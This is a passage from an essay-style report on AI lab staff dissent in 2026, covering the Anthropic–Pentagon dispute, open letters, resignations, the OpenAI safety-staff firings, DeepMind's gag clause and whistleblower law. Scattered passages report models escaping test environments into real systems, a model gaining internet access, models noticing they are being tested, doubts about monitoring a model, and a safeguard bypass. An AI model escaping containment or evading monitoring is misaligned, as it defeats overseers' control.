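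Michael also held against Anthropic a question that one of its executives had asked a contractor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the executive asked about Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the penalties that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation. If asking a contractor how it used a model can help get a company labeled a security risk, managers have a reason to discourage their researchers from asking.

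On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges gave more weight to the military's choice of AI supplier during a war than to one company's financial losses. On 25 September they ruled 2–1 that the designation was lawful. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that good intentions made no difference. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, so it could build its own limits into the next one.

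Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" meant deception, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

The two courts were interpreting different laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. They disagreed about why the government acted. Katsas held that the government excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. That is a reasonable explanation for removing Claude from military systems, but Lin's better explains the public ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors, which a dispute over one contract did not require. If Katsas's reasoning survives, an AI company will be free to criticise military uses of AI, but the government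 may label it a security risk for refusing to supply AI for them.

The Pentagon can therefore continue removing Claude and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*), while Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it, because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

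Anthropic may win too late to regain its Pentagon business. Michael said in June that the department was about two-thirds of the way through its move to other suppliers, according to MeriTalk. A government lawyer said the department meant to finish by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April the company announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun to use it. Amodei met senior White House officials that month to discuss working together. Sakharov's usefulness had protected him in a similar way until the Soviet weapons programme needed him less.

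### What staff at the other labs did

As the deadline approached, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their leaders to "stand together to continue to refuse" the Pentagon's demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). By the evening before the deadline, more than 160 Google employees and 40 OpenAI employees had signed (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). The total later reached nearly 1,000 (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). That was under 1% of the two companies' employees, though many people at Google do not work on AI.

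The letter was meant to solve the problem that had weakened the campaign against Project Maven, which was that other contractors took over the work Google gave up. If every leading lab refused, the Pentagon would have no equally good supplier. But OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the next day, within hours of the government's break with Anthropic.

Sam Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits. According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), OpenAI wanted researchers with security clearances to track how the military used its models and advise the government on the risks. These researchers could see misuse that Anthropic could not, and could raise it directly with officials. But their clearances would restrict what they could tell colleagues, making it harder to turn a complaint into a staff protest.

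Employees publicly questioned OpenAI's agreement, and some customers cancelled their ChatGPT accounts and switched to Claude, as The Decoder reported. Altman told staff that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Fortune (2026). On 2 March he announced changes to the agreement. OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that the new wording barred domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Mills reported on 3 March that the two sides had agreed on the wording but had not yet signed it.

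This was the clearest change to a contract during the dispute, though staff were not the only cause. OpenAI was losing customers and the Pentagon had just cut off one of its own main suppliers, so both had other reasons to settle. The wording was weaker than the letter had asked for. It barred only "intentional" surveillance and tied the ban to existing law, while Anthropic had wanted a limit that went beyond the law. The Intercept (2026) found that OpenAI's muddled explanations raised further questions about how far the company would go to satisfy the government. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal, citing surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation (Fortune, 2026).

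The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees wrote to the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking that Anthropic's two limits also apply to Google's Gemini models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reported that another group of workers called on Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's advances and disclose their contracts with immigration agencies. There is no good evidence that either letter changed a contract, and Google agreed in 2026 to let the military use its models on classified networks.

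Some employees also went to court. In the case before Lin, 38 people from major AI companies filed a brief arguing that the penalties would discourage professional debate among those who best understood the technology. Lin cited the brief in finding that the penalties would deter people from speaking, a point the government had not contested. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a similar brief that OpenAI and Google employees filed in Washington. They lost there, but they had argued in public before judges who could overrule Hegseth, an option Szilard did not have in 1945.

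Anthropic's own researchers may also have influenced its dealings with the Pentagon. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that they "complicated" the company's efforts to reach a deal after the clash, but did not name them or describe what they did. The report is plausible because the best AI researchers are scarce, with pay packages that can reach hundreds of millions of dollars, and Anthropic could not easily replace any who left over a deal. But Amodei had been defending both limits in his own emails since December 2025, so it is impossible to tell whether researchers stopped him from compromising or simply agreed with him.

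### Early access, a delayed model and public shares

The Pentagon dispute was about how the military could use finished models. By June 2026 the government was also getting involved in how companies released them. In 2023, Joe Biden's administration had required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results. Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement in which labs give the government 30 days' access to a model for classified testing before its release. According to The Cairo Review, the order rejects any licensing system, but several AI executives reportedly believe that the government now expects early access.

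The order gives officials no formal power to forbid a model's release, so a researcher who wants a delay still has to persuade the company. But officials may learn about a danger in time to press the company to act, without a researcher having to risk a job by telling them. The tests are classified, however, so employees without clearances may not find out what the government discovered about a model they built, and could argue for a delay without the best evidence for it.

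The government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Claude Fable 5, the version of its Mythos 5 model meant for the public, even though the company's management had judged it ready. Officials believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards, but they published no evidence. Amazon, whose cloud business hosts Anthropic's models, had reportedly alerted them. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions.

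An Anthropic researcher who wanted to influence whether Fable 5 was released would have needed to reach officials, and it was not clear which ones. The Cairo Review describes cloud companies, labs, intelligence agencies and the White House improvising the decision. Amazon could raise its concerns with senior officials, but a researcher would probably have had to go through Anthropic's management or risk an unauthorised disclosure. State involvement can also help people who want more caution, as officials held back a model its developer considered ready, which staff protests at Google and OpenAI had not done.

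Trump also expressed interest in government stakes in AI companies in early June, and his administration had already bought a stake in the chipmaker Intel. If the government held only non-voting shares, management would still decide how to handle researchers' objections. Voting shares or a board seat would give objectors someone in government to lobby. But the government would also have a financial interest in the company's growth, as OpenAI's employees had when they demanded Altman's return in 2023, and it may not want to hear from researchers who think development should slow down.

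Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, said that companies invite nationalization if they threaten white-collar jobs and also refuse to work with the military, according to Wilkins in *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. Karp sells software to the Pentagon and has an interest in other companies cooperating with it. But the threat to use the Defense Production Act shows that his warning has some basis. Hegseth was prepared to consider compelling Anthropic to supply Claude. If he had done so, Amodei and his staff could not have kept the limits without defying a legal order.

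### State steering in China

The Chinese government can steer private labs more easily than the American government can, without owning them. China's official policy on military AI gives the state the final say, with no room for what The Cairo Review calls "the moral veto of a private lab". Managers of a Chinese lab who shared their staff's objections to a military use could therefore promise them very little, and would probably not sue the defence ministry if it disagreed.

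Chinese researchers may have had less military work to object to. The Cairo Review reports no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA. But an American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, was helping China's military and intelligence services.

The Chinese government has also reportedly made it harder for researchers to leave the country. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand over their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither described a general ban. Such limits would still make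 it harder for researchers to threaten credibly to join a foreign lab. Researchers can still move to another Chinese company, and official policy encourages movement between firms and research institutes, but the same government supervises the new employer.

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has good reason to be careful about taking over its leading AI labs. These labs depend on elite engineers, open research and the freedom to experiment, so a lab that the state took over could lose its best people and fall behind even with plenty of computing power. Official plans stress better pay and attracting talent, which suggests that the government sees this risk. If so, Chinese researchers have some bargaining power even without a right to protest.

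The Soviet hydrogen bomb is a strong counterexample, because Sakharov had not chosen to work on it. But Soviet physicists had no private companies competing for them, and many believed their country needed the weapon. A Chinese engineer who dislikes a project can do mediocre work on it or move to a firm making consumer products. Compulsion therefore probably hinders state efforts more in AI than it did in nuclear physics, though there is no documented case of a Chinese lab falling behind for this reason.

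Very little is known about dissent inside Chinese AI labs. There is no well-documented Chinese counterpart to the Google and OpenAI letters, and no researcher there is known to have stopped or changed a project by objecting to it. Researchers may agree with the government, keep quiet out of fear or raise concerns in private. Outsiders cannot tell which, and silence is weak evidence of consent because public protest in China is dangerous. Private objections can also stay hidden for decades, as with Kapitsa's 1945 letters to Stalin, which did not appear in print in the Soviet Union until the late 1980s.

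## Researchers against their own labs, July to November 2026

Early in 2026, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly argued about what the military should be allowed to do with their models. By the summer they were also arguing about how fast the companies should build new ones. Labs find it harder to give way on speed, because slowing down affects everything they sell. In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. The alarm over those incidents makes it difficult to tell how much of what followed the staff caused.

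### An appeal the companies endorsed

Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The signers wanted the US government to back an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. They saw a real risk that this automation would speed up progress until nobody could understand or control the results. They wanted governments and companies to have "the option to buy time" later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

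The letter is hard to call dissent. Its signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; two of the company's other founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark; and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the letter, so their employees took little risk by signing. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of how many of those employees would have signed something their managers opposed.

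The signers also asked nothing of their own employers, so a lab could support *Pacing the Frontier* without changing anything it did. The Google staff who protested against Project Maven in 2018, by contrast, had told their chief executive to give up a contract. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, complained in September that technology companies had long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. His example, reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

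Some signers went further in the personal comments they attached. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, the chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to pace themselves voluntarily, before the government got involved. He said he had signed because the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary.

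Schulman's point is probably the best argument for the letter. Many researchers already worried privately about the pace, but did not know how many people at competing labs shared their worries. In Chicago in 1945, John Simpson had likewise not known that senior colleagues in his own laboratory shared his worries about the bomb. After July 2026 nobody at a leading lab had to wonder whether others were worried too, and a researcher who wanted to go further could point out that the chief executive of Anthropic had signed. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, called it the most important open letter in years, partly because it showed that such an appeal could get this much support.

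The Trump administration was less receptive. The signers had asked for tools to pace AI, not for a pause, but the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause in September, saying China would not join in. "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters," he said. At the end of that month President Trump, who had dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax", signed an agreement with the companies that listed voluntary safety steps and largely left them to police themselves, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Like Szilard when he met James Byrnes in 1945, the signers had reached people with the power to act, but those people cared more about staying ahead of a foreign rival.

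### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the company. He worked on pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

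*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the dangers clearly but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not decide by themselves whether to develop such systems.

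Coxon said he was leaving the AI industry. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he could move to a lab he trusted more. Coxon had already made that move by joining Anthropic, which had a reputation for being more cautious, and he had concluded that it was in the same race.

He gave little evidence of wrongdoing at Anthropic. When Mills interviewed him the next day, he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that it would later, because companies under pressure to race "skip steps in the oversight process". He had worked there for only four months, so he might have missed something. But his public statement that "neither company is acting responsibly" seems to have been a criticism of racing itself, not a report of misconduct he had seen at Anthropic.

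This makes Coxon less useful as a witness than someone who had seen a particular safety test skipped. It barely weakens his argument, which other people could judge without access to Anthropic's files, as they could judge David Parnas's essays on missile defence software. He did offer some inside observations, saying that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and about China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead, and that models noticing they were being tested had become "just a daily fact" of the work.

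Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares had vested, which takes six months there. He said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", an answer to the common suspicion that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he kept a stake in the industry, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives was unlikely to raise their value. He did not say how much the Anthropic shares would have been worth. He probably gave up a smaller part of his wealth than the 85% that Daniel Kokotajlo had been prepared to lose at OpenAI.

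Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, replied publicly while still employed there that "Jacob is correct here", and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) counted two current employees who agreed with Coxon, and Curi wrote that several did.

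Coxon's exit gave colleagues who stayed an occasion to speak. Hirschman had feared the opposite, that people who leave an organisation take their complaints with them. Hubinger and Coxon agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether to keep working on it. Rotblat and his colleagues might have done the same if the Army had let him tell them why he was going.

There is no sign that Anthropic punished Hubinger. Doing so would have been awkward, because the company's leaders had warned of the same danger for years and it had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and disciplining a senior safety researcher for agreeing that AI was dangerous would have drawn even more attention to his views.

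Coxon's posts had more than 115 million views by the following evening. Within days Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds leading models, all said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already written on 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned, that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer. Coxon may have made it harder for the chief executives to stay silent, but their statements did not commit any of them to slow down before the others did.

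### The response in Congress and New York

Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon the day after the resignation, saying he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, because "the very people building this technology" admitted that it could threaten humanity. Rozen reported for Reuters that other Democratic senators called for new AI rules the same week. They included Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the committee that allocates money to federal agencies, and two possible presidential candidates, Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly.

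Coxon was responsible for only part of this. Members of Congress had been questioning the labs about the July incidents for weeks. On 2 September, six days before Coxon resigned, Representative Casar (2026) wrote to Amodei that Anthropic's answers to his questions had been "insufficient" and that it had failed to release the logs he had asked for. Sanders had also been trying to bring AI companies under public control well before September. Coxon helped these politicians by giving them an insider to quote, but in early October the Associated Press still described Congress as inactive on AI.

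Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, gave Coxon his first chance to testify beside the companies when she invited him to a hearing on 5 October. She also invited Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who had worked at Google DeepMind. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send people after Menin's office warned that the council could subpoena them. SpaceXAI did not respond to its invitations and got a subpoena.

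Coxon told the council that the labs had a start-up mindset of moving fast, breaking things and fixing them later. He said this was fine for a photo-sharing app but not for "the most powerful technology ever built". He thought it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI if it stayed on the current path, and said this could end in extinction.

Menin then asked the companies' representatives how likely the worst case was. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know and did not think it mattered whether the risk was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of those was "remotely acceptable". She added that companies should not train models unless they could make an extremely strong case that people would keep them under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", but Dwyer had publicly stated a strict standard. A council member could reasonably have asked how OpenAI planned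 to meet it, since Pachocki had written a month earlier that no lab had solved the problem well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

The council was considering bills that would require outside approval of some AI systems before anyone used them in the city, let people sue over certain harms, and give whistleblowers a share of the fines that companies paid. Although a city cannot decide how a company in California trains its models, it can set conditions for selling them to New Yorkers, and it can bring former researchers and company officials to the same hearing and make the officials answer questions. Menin also invited current employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*).

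### Whether researchers changed OpenAI's policy

Curi's article made the strongest case that researchers were changing what companies did. It described a small group of elite researchers with "extraordinary influence" at OpenAI and other labs. Its main examples were OpenAI's position on state laws and a cancelled political donation.

OpenAI had resisted state regulation and political candidates who supported it. By October it had backed an Illinois bill requiring more transparency and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers and other employees said they had helped push the company to do so. A source close to the Trump administration said researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy. A White House official disputed this and called the company an incredible partner.

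OpenAI's spokesperson acknowledged "a lot of debate inside OpenAI" but said that what the company was seeing in its own technology ultimately drove its positions. This is partly compatible with the employees' account, because researchers see the technology first and tell the executives about it. But it suggests that researchers influenced executives through their test results rather than their protests, and that the executives might have changed their minds even if nobody had protested.

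OpenAI also had reasons to change course that had little to do with its staff. The public was turning against AI, and the security incidents had made some regulation look inevitable. People close to the companies said executives had decided to shape the rules as favourably as possible instead of just opposing them. Backing a bill late, when it may pass anyway, is one way to do that. OpenAI's support for audits in California is also hard to reconcile with Bores's complaint about its lobbying in Massachusetts only weeks before. If its staff had convinced the company that outside audits were a good idea, it would probably have been more consistent.

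An OpenAI investor combined both pressures in one explanation, saying that the chief executives of AI labs have to embrace regulation to keep their best researchers, who are scarce. If so, staff could have an effect without organising a petition, simply because executives worry about who might leave. This is plausible, but researchers would also like it to be true, and no one has published an internal document in which an OpenAI executive gives it as the reason for supporting a bill. Diane Greene did give Google's staff that kind of confirmation over Maven in 2018.

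The cancelled donation is easier to connect to staff objections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had planned to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group, but dropped the plan after some researchers openly criticised the group. Their objection was specific, and a hole in a test environment is not an obvious reason to cancel a political donation. However, funding that kind of campaign had also become awkward while OpenAI was endorsing state bills and politicians were attacking the industry. Cancelling the donation did not change how OpenAI built its models.

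OpenAI paused some of its work on new models twice in late summer and autumn, which was much closer to what Gao and Coxon wanted. In August, following a security incident, it paused parts of its frontier development. From 20 September to 1 October it halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to its November statement *Managing frontier AI risk*. The second pause began twelve days after Coxon resigned, but OpenAI attributed it to a research model that had gained limited access to the internet. Each incident is enough to explain the pause that followed, and there is no evidence that the company stopped because staff demanded it.

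Researchers may still have influenced how readily OpenAI stopped. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on Pachocki's September essay, summarises him as saying that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if it had to, but could not solve the problem alone. Pachocki, who had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, is both a researcher and one of the company's most senior managers. None of the Chicago physicists who signed Szilard's petition had that kind of authority over the atomic bomb project. If Pachocki's views affected the decision to pause, a researcher did help to slow the work, but through his authority as a manager, and the second pause lasted only eleven days.

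### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, the day the second pause ended, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, were researchers who had worked on the company's investigation of its July incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the first report said they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

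OpenAI had itself asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to carry out an independent audit of the incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact inside OpenAI, so he had to give METR information. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported what each of the three said about the reasons they had been given.

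| Employee | Account of the dismissal |
|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | OpenAI told him, in person but not in writing, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. |
| Jasmine Wang | OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it but the department had not done so. |
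| Mikita Balesni | He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests as a corporation. |

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees and an advisory council. They denied doing anything improper with METR. They also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, to *The Information*, a news site that had reported the concerns on 1 September. The concerns were about whether people could still monitor what the model was doing. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve that ability, and the three wrote that he had taken care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them".

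According to Forlini, the letter mainly concerned OpenAI's ability to monitor its advanced models and its work with outside safety organisations such as METR. The three also said their former colleagues had become "afraid to speak". They asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models closely, to protect its habit of open disagreement and to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the organisation. They were particularly worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR, or to give outside auditors much less access.

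OpenAI said the next day that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations, but did not specify them. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the July incident. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

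Parts of both accounts could be true. Korbak could have been doing his job by talking to METR and still have sent it something that company policy did not allow. OpenAI had reason to be strict about information that autumn because details of how it had built Astra had leaked, and Pachocki had hurried to correct what he saw as misunderstandings of them. That would explain an investigation, but it would not show that these three had leaked anything, and OpenAI did not publicly accuse them of leaking.

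The main weakness in OpenAI's account is its lack of detail, which meant nobody outside the company could check the claim of a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI may have had good reasons for withholding details, including the employees' privacy and the risk of a lawsuit. The researchers' account is weakest on motive. Balesni stated his belief, but neither he nor the others produced a document or a witness to show that OpenAI had wanted to punish them for their views. Wang's case is different because reading an executive's email has no obvious connection with safety research, whether or not she had permission.

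According to Korbak, OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and said the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. The Atomic Energy Commission also cited failures of trust, not opinions, when it ruled against Oppenheimer in 1954, but it gave him written charges and published its decision.

The uncertainty may frighten OpenAI's remaining staff more than a clear explanation would. If they knew which email or file had broken the rules, they could avoid doing the same thing and still speak freely about everything else. Without knowing, they are safest telling METR as little as possible. Any auditor a company invites in depends on employees to explain the company's records and to mention what the auditor has not thought to ask about, and those employees depend on the company for their jobs. Coxon and Hubinger, by contrast, had criticised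 their employer in front of millions of people with no known punishment, but neither had handled confidential material for an outside investigator.

Curi described how powerful OpenAI's researchers had become, but in the same article reported the dismissals as a sign that the company would tolerate only so much dissent. The two claims are easier to reconcile if power depends on rank. A scientist whom several labs are competing to hire can attack the company's political donations, while a programme manager probably cannot count on the same tolerance.

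### DeepMind and the lifetime ban on criticism

The dispute at Google DeepMind in London was about a lifelong non-disparagement clause in the employment contracts staff signed when they joined. OpenAI had dropped a similar ban in 2024 after six days of bad publicity. DeepMind's clause remained in place until a research engineer, Sofia Liguori, decided to ignore it.

Liguori had joined DeepMind in May 2023 and worked on using AI to make electricity grids more efficient. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes how Liguori became unhappy about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government, while on maternity leave. When she returned in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues about it and asked to discuss it at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels.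 She said the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a policy against aggressive language.

In April 2026 Liguori and more than 600 colleagues petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, not to let the Pentagon use the company's AI for classified work. Google signed the contract anyway, and she decided that day to leave. She stopped working, used up her sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October. Afterwards she told the BBC that she was speaking out despite the clause. She said she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but that the possibility of being sued was different.

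Another researcher had tried to influence the Pentagon deal privately, with no more success. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes how the former employee sent a proposal to Demis Hassabis, who runs the lab. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but nothing further happened before Google signed. Senior managers had insisted that the company would not sign. Google later told reporters that staff had internal channels for raising concerns about safety and responsibility. That was true, but both researchers had used internal channels with little effect.

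Liguori's resignation led other employees in Britain to check their contracts, where they found similar clauses. Dozens joined an internal discussion, and some compared the rule to George Orwell's *1984*. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one employee who thought the clause was effective even if no court would uphold it, because its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". British law protects some disclosures in the public interest whatever a contract says, but an engineer reading the clause may not know which ones.

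After *The Washington Post* reported on the dispute on 3 November, a Google spokesperson said the company had recently removed the ban on criticism after employment from its contracts for new staff. An executive also told employees in Britain that Google would not enforce the ban against people who had already left. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reported that employees still wanted Google to remove the clause from existing contracts and did not want to rely on a statement about how the company would use it.

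They had good reason to insist. Google's management had already withdrawn its 2018 pledge on weapons, and it could also withdraw an executive's assurance about old contracts, perhaps when a former employee says something much more damaging than Liguori did. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), by 1 December the company was considering amending the old contracts too. If it does, Liguori will have won a lasting change in what her former colleagues are allowed to say, although Google kept the Israeli contract and the Pentagon agreement she resigned over.

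The protest over the clause also helped a campaign, which Liguori had supported before she left, to unionise the London office. In May, 98% of voters in a ballot of DeepMind union members had backed the bid, according to Fortune (2026), though people who had already joined a union were likely to do so. The next vote will cover about 1,200 employees. Organisers told Steinhorn that management had been "timid" about opposing them since the bad publicity, and that the company feared losing researchers it could not easily replace.

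The organisers want a collective agreement that would let staff refuse on ethical grounds to work on particular projects, such as technology that could help a government carry out surveillance or kill civilians indiscriminately. The nine Google engineers who declined to build the air gap in 2018 had no such right and depended on a sympathetic executive. According to the employees, DeepMind has argued that a union could negotiate over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts its members work on.

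## What the law protects: civil servants, contractors and AI company staff

DeepMind's staff are trying to win a right to refuse work through their union because British law gives them only a narrow one. Whistleblower laws, in Britain and elsewhere, mainly protect people who pass on information. Many cover only reports of lawbreaking, so they are more useful to an accountant who finds fraud than to an AI researcher who finds a danger, because training a model that its developer cannot control may be legal.

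Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, illustrate this gap with the July incident in which an escaped OpenAI model reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They argue that it is unclear whether American law would have protected an employee who foresaw the danger and warned a government body. The United States has no single whistleblower statute. Federal law protects private employees who report particular wrongs, such as misleading shareholders, and most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York also covers dangers to the public. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets employees give trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law.

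### Civil servants

Federal employees have had broader protection since the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers disclosures of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority and any "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The danger need not be illegal, and the employee needs only a reasonable belief that it exists. But courts consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. An employee warning about a future superintelligence could show that the harm would be serious, but would have trouble showing that it is likely or near.

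The Act also doesn't protect disagreements about lawful policy, unless the employee believes the policy creates such a danger or involves other serious misconduct. A researcher who told Congress that her agency was moving too fast might therefore get no protection. She would have a better case if she reported that a particular model had evaded its safeguards and was due to be deployed the following month.

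A civil servant can take unclassified information to the press if no statute forbids its release. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, lost her job in 2004 after telling *The Washington Post* that staff shortages were endangering the public. She did not win reinstatement until 2011.

A civil servant punished for a disclosure can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency, and then go to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' appeals. The employee has to show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The agency then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. The Board can order reinstatement, back pay and damages. Presidents appoint the leaders of both bodies, which limits their independence. Trump dismissed the Special Counsel in February 2025,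 and for part of that year the Board had too few members to decide cases.

The Act does not cover the CIA, the NSA and other intelligence agencies, and the FBI has a separate system. The Act also excludes people in confidential or policy-making posts. That exclusion could grow because the Trump administration has set out to move about 50,000 career posts into a new policy-related category with fewer protections.

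### Who may lawfully receive a secret

The Whistleblower Protection Act protects disclosures of classified information to the Special Counsel or to an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within and reports to both its head and Congress. It also protects giving classified information to Congress if an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it does not reveal intelligence sources or methods. Employees must still use secure channels and speak to people cleared to hear the information.

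This is a much better route than Szilard had in 1945, when his petition to the president had to pass through the general who ran the bomb project. It still depends on the independence of the official who receives the concern. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the one at the Defense Department. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

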